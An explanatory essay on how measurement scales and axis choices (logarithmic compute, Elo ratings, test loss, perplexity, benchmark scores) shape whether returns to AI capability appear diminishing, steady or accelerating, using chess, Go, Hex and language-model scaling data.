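# How the choice of scale makes returns to AI capability look diminishing, steady or explosive

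## What "returns to capability" means and how a change of scale alters its shape

"Returns" to AI capability means how much a chosen result improves as an input increases. The input is most often compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train or run an AI system. The result may be a test score, the length of the jobs a system can finish, or money. Since about 2020, developers have relied on scaling laws, which are statistical patterns linking compute, data and model size to performance. The next unit of spending may bring less than the last one, the same or more. Which of these is true affects how long companies will keep investing, how much a lead in computing power is worth to a country, and whether AI systems that improve AI systems could set off runaway progress. People who agree about the data still disagree about the returns, and much of the disagreement comes from the units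 they use to plot them.

Two essays from early 2025 show the disagreement. In *The Scaling Paradox*, the philosopher Toby Ord looked at charts that OpenAI had published with its o1 model. They show accuracy on hard school mathematics problems rising in a nearly straight line as compute grows, with compute plotted on a logarithmic scale. Ord read the lines as "very serious diminishing returns". A month later, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, described the same relationship in *Three Observations*, writing that a model's intelligence roughly equals the logarithm of the resources that go into it. But Altman saw no reason for exponentially growing investment to stop in the near future.

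### From resources to capability, and from capability to results

A data centre's effects depend on two relations. The first is between resources and capability, meaning how well a system performs tasks, regardless of the units used to measure it. The second is between capability and results such as revenue or scientific discoveries. Altman's logarithm describes the first relation, but his case for investing rests on the second. He holds that the social and economic value of linearly rising intelligence is super-exponential, so each equal step of intelligence multiplies value by a bigger factor than the step before. Ord hardly disagrees with Altman about the first relation and reaches a similar conclusion overall, remarking that measures of AI quality scale very poorly with resources while real-world impacts may scale much better.

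Suppose that every tenfold increase in compute adds one unit of capability, and that each unit multiplies economic value by five. Value then grows exponentially with capability, but ten times the compute brings only five times the value, so an investor who plots dollars of value against operations of compute sees diminishing returns. If each unit multiplied value by ten, value would grow in proportion to compute, and if by twenty, it would grow faster. Whether returns to compute diminish therefore depends on the size of the multiplier, not only on value being exponential in capability. If value grows super-exponentially, the multiplier itself rises with capability, and it may pass ten or level off before it gets there.

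Strictly speaking, "returns to capability" means what additional capability achieves, so capability is the input. Many writers use the phrase loosely for the capability gained from more compute, which makes compute the input, and some go straight from compute to money, a link that is hard to check. In the *Scaling Series Discussion Thread* (2026), which Tremlett and Ord opened to readers, someone raised a pair of OpenAI graphs in which compute and revenue each roughly tripled every year. Ord doubted that the compute had caused the revenue in that proportion, because revenue also depends on customers' demand for more intelligence and on competition between firms. He thought it more likely that growing revenue was paying for the compute.

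Returns to any input are diminishing if each equal step adds less to the result than the last, linear if each adds the same, and accelerating if each adds more. These cases correspond to a negative, zero or positive second derivative of the result with respect to the input. Diminishing returns are still gains, and a logarithm, for example, has diminishing returns everywhere but rises without limit.

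### Straight lines on different axes

What counts as an "equal step" depends on the axis. Equal distances represent equal amounts on an ordinary axis but equal ratios on a logarithmic one, where 1, 10 and 100 are evenly spaced. Ord puts the training compute of GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-4, successive OpenAI language models, at about 4×10²¹, 3×10²³ and 2×10²⁵ operations. On an ordinary axis from zero to GPT-4, GPT-3 is 1.5% of the way along and GPT-2 is practically at zero. On a logarithmic axis the three are almost evenly spaced, each a little under two orders of magnitude (factors of ten) from the next.

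A straight line therefore means different things depending on how the axes are scaled. If only the vertical axis is logarithmic, it means exponential growth, in which output multiplies by a fixed factor with each equal step of input. Charts of Moore's law, the long-run doubling of transistor counts, look like this, and as Ord observes in *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* (2025), their straight lines understate the progress. If only the horizontal axis is logarithmic, as on the o1 charts, a straight line means that output gains a fixed amount each time input multiplies by ten, and the chart makes the returns look better than they are.

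When both axes are logarithmic, a straight line represents a power law, y = k·xᵃ, and its slope is the exponent a. A rising power law has diminishing returns when a is below 1, linear returns when a is 1, and accelerating returns when a is above 1. All three appear as straight lines, and stretching the axes to fill the frame can make them look equally steep, so a reader can tell them apart only by the numbers along the axes.

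Calendar dates make a less obvious logarithmic axis. Ord cites estimates from the research group Epoch AI that training compute has grown about fourfold a year, while better algorithms have cut the compute needed for a given performance by about a factor of three each year. Effective compute, which adjusts for better algorithms, has therefore grown roughly twelvefold a year. When a quantity grows by a constant factor each year, its logarithm rises by a constant amount, so equal steps in time are equal steps on a logarithmic scale. *Intelligence scales as the logarithm of compute and data* explicitly replaces each year on a chart of test results with one order of magnitude of effective compute. A chart of scores by release date is thus approximately a chart of scores against the logarithm of effective compute, including when it shows steady progress.

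### What each kind of scale permits

Whether the gaps on an axis mean anything depends on how people assigned the numbers. Psychologists faced this problem before AI researchers did. In the 1930s a committee of the British Association for the Advancement of Science spent seven years on whether sensation could be measured, and its members ended as divided as they began. In *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*, Stevens (1946) proposed classifying scales by which changes to their numbers leave them just as useful. He distinguished four kinds. The simplest, which only names things, isn't relevant here.

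| Kind of scale | Relabellings that leave it intact | Comparisons it permits | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinal | Any that keeps the order | Greater or less | Hardness of minerals |
| Interval | x′ = ax + b, with a positive | Also whether two gaps are equal, or one gap is twice another | Degrees Celsius, calendar dates |
| Ratio | x′ = ax, with a positive | Also whether one value is twice another | Length, weight, number of operations |

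An ordinal scale stays valid under any rescaling that preserves order, but an interval scale does not if the rescaling changes the relative sizes of the gaps. The step from 10 to 20 degrees Celsius equals the step from 20 to 30, and the two steps remain equal in Fahrenheit. But 20 degrees Celsius is not twice as hot as 10, because the zero is a convention. Stevens added that only ratio scales properly allow logarithmic transformations. On this view, it is valid to take the logarithm of compute but not of an IQ score.

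Stevens himself used intelligence as an example. He described its scales as ordinal ones that try to approximate interval ones, but he never quite settled the matter. A 1959 table reproduced in *S. S. Stevens Revisited* lists raw scores as ordinal and standard scores, which include IQ, as interval with a question mark. The essay *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* applies the same distinctions to AI, using a maths test as an illustration. If one person scores 6 out of 10 and another scores 4, the first is probably better at maths, but it would be absurd to say 50% better.

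Describing returns as "diminishing" means comparing the size of one gain with the next, which requires at least an interval scale on both axes. Saying "capability doubles every year" requires a ratio scale, which also has a true zero.

### How relabelling bends a curve

Let y be some result and x an input, with y = f(x). Now relabel the input as u, so that x = g(u), where g is increasing. Applying the chain rule twice gives the curvature of the same data on the new axis:

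d²y/du² = f''(g(u))·g'(u)² + f'(g(u))·g''(u)

The term f''·g'² is the old curvature times a positive number, so it keeps the old sign. The term f'·g'' is curvature added by the relabelling. If g is a straight line, as when Celsius becomes Fahrenheit, g'' is zero and the curvature keeps its sign, which is why an interval scale is enough to tell whether returns are diminishing or accelerating. If g bends upward, f'·g'' is positive and counteracts any diminishing returns in f. Returns change from diminishing to accelerating once g''/g'² exceeds −f''/f', even though every observation and ranking stays the same.

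Take y = √compute as an illustration, not an empirical law. When compute is 1, 100 and 10,000, y is 1, 10 and 100. Three people plot these points, each against a different input.

| Input axis | Values of the input | Gain in y per unit of input, from the lowest point to the middle one | Gain per unit, from the middle point to the highest | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | 1, 100, 10,000 | 0.091 | 0.0091 | Diminishing |
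| Parameters | 1, 10, 100 | 1 | 1 | Linear |
| Logarithm of compute (base 10) | 0, 2, 4 | 4.5 | 45 | Accelerating (exponential) |

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a neural network, and the table assumes that their count grows as the square root of compute. This is because training compute is roughly proportional to parameters multiplied by the amount of training text, and compute-optimal training, the recipe that gets the best predictions from a fixed amount of compute, increases both in step. Doubling the parameters then takes about four times the compute, the figure given under *Intelligence scales as the logarithm of compute and data*. With x = u², the old curvature contributes −1/u and the relabelling contributes +1/u, so they cancel exactly. The square-root relation can easily fail in practice, because a developer who wants a model that takes little compute to run will train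 a small one on far more text than the recipe recommends.

If y = √x and the horizontal axis shows u = log₁₀ x, then y = 10^(u/2), so y grows tenfold each time x grows a hundredfold. The curve therefore looks exponential on this axis, even though y is correctly described as the square root of x.

The vertical axis is just as easy to rescale. Squaring the values of y gives 1, 100 and 10,000, which rise linearly with compute. Raising y to the fourth power makes returns to compute accelerate. Taking the logarithm of y puts the points on a straight line against orders of magnitude of compute, which is the picture Ord and Altman both had in mind.

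Compute has a true zero and a natural unit, and measurement theory allows us to plot either compute or its logarithm. The choice depends on whether we want to know what one more data centre would add or what ten times as many would. For capability, however, there is no agreed procedure for showing that two gaps are equal, so we can't say whether y, its square or its logarithm is the right scale.

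### The candidate scales

These are the scales on which people argue about AI progress:

- Raw compute counts arithmetic operations and is a ratio scale.
- The logarithm of compute counts orders of magnitude, so that every tenfold increase is one equal step.
- Effective compute states how much compute an older method would need to match a system's performance.
- Parameter count gives the size of a model, whatever the amount of text it learned from.
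- Test loss measures how badly a language model predicts unseen text, so lower is better, and Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposed that developers compare their models by it.
- A benchmark score is usually the share of a fixed set of tasks that a system gets right, and it can't rise above 100% however good the system becomes.
- An IQ score places a person relative to a human population, with the average at 100 and, on most tests, a standard deviation of 15 points.
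- An Elo rating, familiar from chess, measures playing strength so that a fixed rating gap always gives the same expected result between two players.
- A capability index combines many benchmarks through item response theory, a statistical method that infers ability and difficulty together from who answers what correctly; Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* describes one that gives each model a single number.
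- A time horizon is the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that a model completes half the time: 4 hours and 50 minutes for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, in the example that opens AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026), an interview with a researcher at the evaluation organisation METR.
- Money can be an input, as the cost of a training run or of a single task, or a result, as revenue or wider economic value.

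Lizka (2026), in *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem*, argues that arithmetic on scores reveals nothing real unless the scores have natural units, such as hours or dollars, that exist outside any test. Percentages of an arbitrary set of questions don't meet this condition. But natural units alone don't make a score a measure of capability. Going from one-hour tasks to two-hour tasks need not take the same improvement in ability as going from two-hour tasks to three-hour tasks, even though both steps add one hour.

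Some of these scales are nearly relabellings of one another. Perplexity, for instance, is the exponential of test loss. Both rank models identically, but each equal drop in loss divides perplexity by the same factor, so when loss falls steadily, perplexity falls ever more slowly. Similarly, the y-axis essay argues that Epoch AI's capability index, which rises in a shallow straight line, and METR's time horizons, which curve upward, are essentially the same graph with a transformed vertical axis.

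Other pairs of scales measure different things, and the curvature formula can't convert between them. Test loss describes a model after pretraining, the stage in which it learns to predict text. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, points out that test loss does not depend on the later reinforcement learning that teaches models to solve problems and write code. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 score nearly alike on OpenAI's loss data despite being almost three years apart, and attributes most of the progress between them to training after pretraining and the shift to reasoning models. Relabelling the loss scale can't show gains that loss doesn't measure. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate from the same data that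 the decline in the logarithm of perplexity sped up from about 0.022 a year between 2022 and early 2026 to about 0.156 a year since.

The choice of tasks can matter as much as the choice of units. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated* found an acceleration around the arrival of reasoning models, but a single straight line best fit one of its four metrics, an index from the coding benchmark WeirdML V2. That benchmark allows models only five attempts and no outside tools, and recent reinforcement learning has not concentrated on those conditions. Models may have improved less at that kind of work, in which case the straight line reflects their actual progress rather than the choice of scale.

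## One set of chess results on several axes

Programmers and tournament organisers have recorded the hardware and results of chess programs for about sixty years. In *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022) compared computing power with performance in chess, Go, weather forecasting, protein structure prediction and oil exploration. In all five domains, performance rose by a roughly constant amount with each tenfold increase in computing power. The paper contrasts this with the power law between inputs and outputs that standard economic theory assumes, and concludes that linear progress takes exponentially more computing. The philosopher David Thorstad has used the finding to argue against an intelligence explosion. In chess and Go, though, the contrast with a power law comes from the rating scale, because the same results follow a power law when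 we convert the ratings into odds of winning.

### Five domains and their regressions

The chess data run from 1957, when Alex Bernstein's program played a full game, to 2019. Thompson and colleagues measured the strength of programs before 2006 by their matches against humans, and of later programs by their results in the World Computer Chess Championship. For chess, compute means the number of positions a program examines per second while playing. The Go data start in 1990 because little information survives about earlier hardware. They inferred Go ratings from the ranks of human opponents and the handicap stones in each game. For weather, they compared the computing capacity of NOAA, the US weather agency, with its errors in forecasting temperatures three to seven days ahead.

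They had less data for the other two domains. They read roughly 200 publications from CASP, a recurring contest in predicting how proteins fold, but could extract computing figures for only five systems. They planned to study four oil companies but kept only BP, using its exploratory offshore wells. ExxonMobil and Total had too few data points, and Chevron's recorded drilling success often jumped between 0 and 100% from one year to the next.

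For each domain, they fitted a straight line to performance against the base-10 logarithm of compute. As a check, they compared the changes in performance between consecutive observations with the changes in compute.

| Domain | Measure of performance | Gain per tenfold compute | Variation explained by compute | Gain per tenfold, from changes only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Elo rating | 242 points | 88% | 93 points |
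| Go | Elo rating | 246 points | 49% | 209 points |
| Weather | Temperature error, three to seven days ahead | 0.30 to 0.36 °F less error | 73–94% | 0.21 °F less error at three days; no clear effect beyond |
| Protein folding | Match to the real structure, from 0 to 100 | 6.7 points | 87% | 7.5 points |
| Oil (BP) | Drilling success rate, with the time trend removed | 43 percentage points | 85% | 22 percentage points |

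The 49–94% attributed to compute includes the effect of anything else that improved at the same pace, such as the better algorithms programmers wrote over the same decades. Thompson and colleagues accept that their figures implicitly include the algorithmic changes needed to take advantage of the hardware. They also cite an estimate that a modern chess program, running on an ordinary 1994 processor, would have played at the level of the world champion Garry Kasparov. IBM's Deep Blue needed a supercomputer examining 200 million positions per second to beat him. This contrast is hard to reconcile with the idea that everything except compute accounts for only 12% of progress in chess.

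The last column addresses a different worry, that two series that both rise for decades will correlate even if neither affects the other. On this check, the chess estimate falls to 93 Elo with a standard error of 55, and changes in compute explain only 3% of the variation in changes of rating. Thompson and colleagues reply that the check is strict because it requires performance to respond immediately, whereas programmers may need time to exploit new machines. They base their case for causation instead on experiments within each field, such as NOAA's tests of whether a forecast improves when the model runs for longer than the daily schedule allows. Such experiments are good evidence that compute helps, but not that ten times the compute would add 242 points to any particular chess program's rating, so I would treat that figure as the slope of a historical trend.

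### From rating points to odds

The fitted line for chess is

Elo = 1,078 + 242 · log₁₀(positions per second)

This curve flattens quickly when plotted against raw compute. A program that examines a million positions per second gains 73 points from a second million positions per second and 43 from a third. A machine as fast as Deep Blue would gain about half a point from one more million. The same formula is a straight line when plotted against the logarithm of compute, rising 242 points with every tenfold increase.

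What does a gap of 242 points mean on the board? Elo ratings predict a player's expected score, counting a win as 1 and a draw as ½. For a player rated d points above the opponent, the expected score is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

and the odds, meaning the points this player should take for each point the opponent takes, are

E / (1 − E) = 10^(d/400)

Setting d to 242 gives 10^0.605, or about 4. On the historical trend, then, a program with ten times its opponent's compute should take four points for every one it gives up. More generally, k times the compute gives a lead of 242 · log₁₀ k, so

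odds = 10^(242 · log₁₀ k / 400) = k^0.605

Doubling the compute adds 242 × 0.301, or 73 points, and multiplies the odds by 2^0.605, which is about 1.5.

| Compute relative to the opponent | Elo lead | Odds | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1× | 0 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 2× | 73 | 1.5 to 1 | 60% |
| 10× | 242 | 4 to 1 | 80% |
| 100× | 484 | 16 to 1 | 94% |
| 1,000× | 726 | 65 to 1 | 98.5% |

Measured in odds, returns to raw compute still diminish, though far more gently than in Elo. Each extra unit of compute adds 0.34 to the odds between 1× and 10×, 0.14 between 10× and 100×, and 0.05 between 100× and 1,000×. With compute on a logarithmic axis, the odds grow exponentially, because each tenfold increase in compute multiplies them by four.

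If a program starts with the same compute as its opponent, its gains in expected score shrink even on the logarithmic axis, from 30 percentage points for the first tenfold increase to 14 for the second and about 4 for the third. If it starts far behind, the gains grow at first. It scores 6% with a hundredth of its opponent's compute, 20% with a tenth, and 50% with equal compute. The returns on this axis therefore depend on the choice of opponent.

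### Why a straight Elo line is a power law

The reason lies in how Elo ratings work. Neumann and Gros (2022), in *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model*, start from the Bradley–Terry model, a standard statistical model of contests, which gives each player a positive number γ for playing strength. Player i's expected score against player j is γᵢ / (γᵢ + γⱼ), so the odds are simply the ratio of the two strengths. An Elo rating is the logarithm of that strength:

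r = 400 · log₁₀ γ

If ratings rise by c points with each tenfold increase in compute, strength is proportional to compute raised to the power c/400. For chess the exponent is 242/400, or 0.605, and for Go it is 0.615.

Elo uses a logarithm for convenience, turning ratios of strength into differences in rating so that a fixed gap always predicts the same result. The logarithm also makes any power law in strength look like linear gains from exponential compute. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) describes the historical chess and Go results as power laws in strength. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) fits Elo as a straight line against the logarithm of compute, instead of a power law, because Elo is already logarithmic.

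Thompson and colleagues also fitted a power law to the Elo ratings themselves. This gave an exponent of 0.05 for chess, which they took as a sign of how little each unit of computing adds. But Elo has no true zero. Adding 1,000 points to every rating would change no predictions, yet for a program rated 2,000 it would cut the exponent from about 0.05 to 0.035. The exponent of 0.6 for playing strength would stay the same, because adding a constant to every rating multiplies every strength by the same factor.

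The rating formula doesn't account for the whole finding. If deeper search had stopped helping, Elo would have levelled off even on the logarithmic axis. The way chess programs search is also a plausible reason for the straight line. They look ahead in plies, each a move by one player, and the number of positions multiplies with every ply. With ten moves to consider each time, four plies means 10,000 positions and five means 100,000. *On the Impact of Information Technologies on Society* (2012) puts one extra ply at about 200 Elo. In this simplified game, ten times the compute therefore adds one ply and about 200 points, which is also what the Deep Blue team assumed when planning its hardware.

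The formula also doesn't explain the other three domains, where nobody took a logarithm of the results. The problem there is that the measures have limits. NOAA's three-day forecasts were off by 3.0 °F on average in 2017. If the trend is a straight line, with each tenfold increase in compute removing 0.33 °F, the error reaches zero after nine more orders of magnitude, which is not believable. In Thompson and colleagues' power-law fit to the same forecasts, each tenfold increase cuts the error by about 8%, which would leave an error of 1.4 °F after those nine orders of magnitude. The power law explains 92% of the variation and the straight line 94%, so the existing data hardly favour one over the other.

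BP's wells are a more extreme case. The company's computing power grew about 200,000-fold between 1999 and 2020, or 5.3 orders of magnitude. A gain of 43 percentage points per order of magnitude would raise the success rate by about 228 points, on a scale that ends at 100. The fit avoids this impossible result only because it also includes an estimate that drilling became harder by 14 points a year as the easier sites ran out. The gain credited to compute depends heavily on the size of that opposing trend.

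### Draws, and curves that flatten anyway

Stockfish's developers note in their documentation that the strongest chess programs now draw almost every game against each other from balanced openings, which shrinks the rating gaps between them. Their example is a match with 19 wins, 2 losses and 79 draws. The formula above gives a gap of about 60 Elo for that result, or about 390 if the draws are excluded.

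In the forum thread *How many Elo points change for a doubling of uP time?*, Adam Hair reported an experiment in which the chess program Gaviota played against itself, with one side searching twice as many positions per move. The doubling was worth 194 Elo at 2,000 positions per move, but only 124 at 128,000. Without the draws, the figures were 265 and 245. So in this one program, most of what looks like diminishing returns to search came from counting a draw as half a win. Since that is a scoring convention, it would be odd to treat this part of the decline as a fact about intelligence.

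Still, other curves flatten considerably on a logarithmic axis. *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (Braun, 2026) trained a small chess network and then gave it more search per move. Going from 100 to 1,000 searches added 469 Elo, and the next two tenfold increases added 189 and 137. Some of the flattening may again be due to draws, which made up 56 of the 100 games in the match behind the final rating. The deeper searches also ran more branches in parallel, which can make a search less accurate. The ratings depend on a published calibration of Stockfish.

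Single programs flatten like this, yet the trend from 1957 to 2019 is very straight. One likely reason is that programmers kept replacing their programs. A series of flattening curves, each starting higher than the last, can form a straight line along the top. The trend also calls for caution because the chess series switches from human opponents to computer ones in 2006, and Stockfish's developers warn that ratings from different pools of opponents are hard to compare.

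### Neural networks trained for the purpose

Controlled experiments avoid much of this by keeping the learning method the same and changing only the size of the network or the length of training. In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, Jones (2021) used AlphaZero, an algorithm that learns a game entirely by playing against itself, to play Hex, in which two players race to connect opposite sides of a board and a draw is impossible. Jones trained about 200 networks, ranging in size from a single neuron to eight layers of 1,024 neurons, on boards from 3×3 to 9×9, and saved 2,800 snapshots during training. The snapshots played about 700 million matches. Jones set the top of the rating scale using a program that plays perfectly on small boards.

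Jones took the best player at each level of training compute. Plotted against the logarithm of compute, these players' Elo ratings start flat at the level of random play, rise in a straight line, and flatten again at perfect play. The same slope, about 500 Elo per tenfold increase in compute, fitted all the board sizes, although each step up in board size multiplied the compute needed for perfect play by seven.

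A slope of 500 means an exponent of 1.25, so playing strength in Hex grows faster than compute. The same matches show diminishing returns if we plot Elo against raw compute, steady returns if we plot Elo against the logarithm of compute, and accelerating returns if we plot strength against raw compute. Jones summarized the result by saying that a player with twice the compute wins about two thirds of the time. Neumann and Gros noticed that those odds, 2 to 1, correspond to an exponent of exactly 1, at which strength is proportional to compute. They put the exponent in Jones's data at about 1.3. When Jones instead rated every player against a single strong opponent, the slope was noisier but steeper, at about 600 Elo, so the exponent probably exceeds 1.

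Neumann and Gros ran similar experiments on two other games, Connect Four and Pentago, with networks 4 to 256 neurons wide and six training runs for each setting. Strength grew as compute to the power 0.55 in both games. It grew as the number of parameters to the power 0.88 in Connect Four and 0.87 in Pentago, when training was long enough not to limit the larger networks. Ratings stopped rising only near perfect play, which Neumann and Gros confirmed with programs that solve Connect Four exactly and Pentago almost exactly. They could not explain why their exponent for compute was less than half the one for Hex, but suggested that the games or the shape of the networks might be the cause.

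A toy contest described by Jones provides a benchmark for all these slopes. Each player draws as many random numbers as it has units of compute, and the highest number wins. *When Agents Slow Down* (Liu, Mang and colleagues, 2026) proves the general version. If one side makes n independent attempts at a task and the other makes m, all from the same distribution of quality, every attempt is equally likely to be the best. The odds are therefore n to m, and the rating gap is 400 · log₁₀(n/m). Trying again and keeping the best attempt adds 400 Elo per tenfold increase in compute, whatever the task, so a straight line on an Elo chart is not evidence that a system is learning.

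| Players | Compute counted | Elo per tenfold | Exponent of strength | Odds from a doubling | Strength against raw compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Connect Four and Pentago networks | Training | 220 | 0.55 | 1.5 to 1 | Diminishing |
| Chess programs, 1957–2019 | Speed during play | 242 | 0.605 | 1.5 to 1 | Diminishing |
| Go programs since 1990 | Speed during play | 246 | 0.615 | 1.5 to 1 | Diminishing |
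| Best of many independent attempts | Number of attempts | 400 | 1 | 2 to 1 | Linear |
| Hex networks | Training | 500 | 1.25 | 2.4 to 1 | Accelerating |

Some rows measure compute used for training, and others measure compute used during play. These are different inputs, even though Jones found that in Hex a tenfold increase in training compute could replace roughly a fifteenfold increase in compute during play.

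### From board games to general capability

Games are unusually well suited to studying scales because they produce wins and losses. Readers can convert Elo to odds and back without losing information, and can check the predictions against more games. Liu and colleagues show that the method extends some way beyond games. They had four AI agents work on fourteen open-ended programming and research problems, compared the agents' best solutions at different stages, and turned the rankings into Elo. At small budgets, several agents gained more than the 400 points per tenfold increase in budget that independent attempts would earn. At the largest budgets, all four had fallen below that rate in the pooled results.

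An Elo rating measures how reliably one player beats another, which isn't the same as how much better it plays. Neumann and Gros had to add a little randomness to their networks' choice of moves, since two players would otherwise repeat the same game. They kept it small because more randomness would have shrunk the rating differences. The size of an Elo gap therefore depends partly on how much luck the contest involves.

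Elo also assumes that players can be ranked in a single order. Jones gives rock-paper-scissors as a game where ratings are uninformative, because every strategy beats one rival and loses to another. Hex passed Jones's checks for this problem. General capability may well have it, since one system can be better at programming and worse at translation, and no agreed contest would settle which is stronger overall. Even within one game, Neumann and Gros found that their networks' test loss, on positions from a game solver, was a poor guide to how playing strength scaled.

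The exponents vary so much between simple board games that I see little reason to expect chess's 0.6 to hold for writing software or doing research. Strength also may not be what we care about. Fogelson and colleagues observe that a cheap smartphone can now beat any human chess champion. A stronger program is therefore no use to someone who only wants to beat the champion, though it still helps someone entering a computer chess tournament.

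## The view that returns diminish steeply with compute and money

Chess programs needed ten times as much computing power for each 242 rating points they gained, and Toby Ord sees much the same pattern in language models. In a series of essays that began in January 2025, he argues that AI developers spend exponentially more on each equal improvement, and that logarithmic axes have made this easy to overlook.

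In *The Scaling Paradox*, Ord starts from the o1 charts, where each equal gain in accuracy multiplies the compute needed by the same factor. Computer scientists usually take such exponential growth in compute as a sign that a method is poorly suited to a problem, and Ord associates it with brute force, in which a program tries one candidate answer after another.

GPT-3 and GPT-4 each took about 70 times as much compute as the GPT model before. Ord agrees that each was noticeably better than its predecessor, but thinks that in any other area of life people would hope for a visible improvement from 70 times the resources. Three more steps of that size would take about 340,000 times GPT-4's compute.

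Ord thinks returns diminish steeply even as algorithms improve. Suppose reaching accuracy a takes compute C = k·e^(ba). With Epoch AI's figure of a threefold annual saving from algorithms, k falls to a third each year but b stays the same, so each equal gain in accuracy still multiplies the compute needed by the same factor. At that rate, algorithms alone would produce a gain the size of one GPT generation about every four years.

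### Twenty doublings to halve the loss

OpenAI's 2020 paper *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, by Jared Kaplan and colleagues, set out the scaling laws that encouraged this spending. Its charts plot test loss against compute, data and parameters, with both axes logarithmic and stretched to fill the frame. Ord points out that the inputs vary over many orders of magnitude, while the loss varies over about half of one.

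For compute, the law is

loss ∝ C^(−0.05)

Halving the loss therefore takes about a million times the compute (2^(1/0.05) = 2²⁰). On the chart, loss falls from 6 to 3 as compute grows by six orders of magnitude. Ord defines accuracy as 1/loss, so that higher is better. The compute required then grows as the 20th power of accuracy (C = k·a²⁰), the data as the 11th and the number of parameters as the 13th. These requirements grow polynomially, which is formally better than exponential growth, but computer scientists rarely meet powers above 3 in methods they regard as practical.

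Ord thinks returns look slightly worse in light of the 2022 Chinchilla paper, which revised how to divide compute between model size and training text. Its curve of loss against compute bends a little on the same kind of chart, so further gains need even more compute than a power law predicts.

Recent figures suggest that the exponent hasn't moved much. *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026), from the coding-AI company Magic, reports its models' losses at roughly 10²¹ to 10²⁴ operations. Over that range, loss fell from 0.246 to 0.194 bits per byte on unseen code, from 0.527 to 0.383 on research papers and from 0.890 to 0.587 on mathematical reasoning. The corresponding exponents are about 0.03, 0.05 and 0.06. Yet Magic matched DeepSeek V4 Pro, a leading Chinese open model, with about a fiftieth of the compute. This fits Ord's description well, since the constant changed greatly and the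 exponent hardly at all, although Magic tested its models on different text from OpenAI's.

Some improvements do change the exponent, because they save a larger share of the compute in larger training runs. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an example with invented numbers. Mixture of experts, a design that uses only part of the network for each piece of text, might cut the compute needed by a factor of 1.1 at 10²⁰ operations and a factor of 4 at 10²⁵. This would raise an exponent of 0.05 to about 0.056, so halving the loss would take 260,000 times the compute instead of a million times, and the effects of several such improvements would compound.

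Small experiments would mostly miss these gains. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models on combinations of public methods and datasets from 2019 to 2025. At 10¹⁹ operations, better data had cut the compute needed by a factor of 12.0 and better models by a factor of 3.7. If the two factors multiply, the total is about 44 over six years, or a little less than a doubling each year.

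### The same loss in other units

Ord's 20th power depends on treating 1/loss as accuracy. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains how loss is calculated. The model predicts each next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text, and a developer takes the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the correct one. The loss is the average of these values, measured in nats. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, and is roughly the number of equally likely options the model is choosing between.

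A loss of 6 nats means a perplexity of e⁶, or about 403, and a loss of 3 nats means one of e³, or about 20. So the millionfold increase in compute that doubles accuracy by Ord's measure also raises the typical probability of the right token from about 1 in 403 to about 1 in 20.

No model can reach zero loss, because some text is unpredictable however much a reader knows. Researchers call the unavoidable part irreducible loss. In *Extrapolating GPT-N performance*, the power laws relate compute to reducible loss, which is the rest. The table assumes an irreducible loss of 1.7 nats for illustration.

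| Measure of success | At a loss of 6 | At a loss of 3 | Gain from a millionfold increase in compute | Average exponent | Returns to raw compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/loss | 0.17 | 0.33 | 2× | 0.05 | Diminishing |
| 1/(loss − 1.7) | 0.23 | 0.77 | 3.3× | 0.09 | Diminishing |
| Probability of the next token | 0.0025 | 0.05 | 20× | 0.22 | Diminishing |
| Probability of the next ten tokens | 9×10⁻²⁷ | 9×10⁻¹⁴ | 10¹³× | 2.2 | Accelerating |

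The probability that a model reproduces ten exact tokens is hardly a better measure of capability than 1/loss, since few people need a model to do that. But a lot of useful work does depend on getting many steps right in a row, and 1/loss isn't the natural unit of capability either.

Subtracting the floor from the loss raises Ord's exponent but doesn't change the twentyfold gain in probability, because the subtraction divides every perplexity by the same number.

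A floor would also explain the bend in the Chinchilla curve. If reducible loss follows an exact power law, total loss must flatten as it approaches the floor, which bends the line in the direction Ord describes. Ord is right that total loss then improves more slowly than a power law, but the cause would be the unpredictability of text, not extra compute helping the model less.

### Falling short of the forecast

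Gwern, an independent writer on AI, objects to calling diminishing returns a discovery. In November 2024, Bloomberg reported that a large new OpenAI model had missed its expected performance. In comments under Econlib's *The importance of diminishing returns*, Gwern replied that returns had diminished "right from the start" and that developers had used the power laws to design their models. Gwern would consider it news only if a model did worse than the power law predicted, and defines "diminishing returns" the same way in *Scaling ‘Diminishing Returns’*.

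That definition makes the claim testable and separates several disappointments that news reports tend to treat as one. A model might predict text less accurately than forecast. It might match the forecast but not improve on benchmarks, or improve on benchmarks without users noticing. Or its developer might have increased compute only tenfold when earlier generations had led people to expect a hundredfold increase.

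OpenAI's loss figures for 2022 to 2026 don't show whether its models beat the forecast, because they are plotted against dates. Raschka wants to see them plotted against training compute. The sevenfold faster decline that Cotra and Denain found since February 2026 could come from more compute, better methods or both. In *gw's Shortform*, on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) proposed the mundane default explanation that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then applied two years of research at once and used computing power that had become available in the meantime. According to Mowshowitz, Ord suspects that the curve's shape is a measurement artefact. Mowshowitz doubts this but notes that OpenAI tested its models on a small amount of text.

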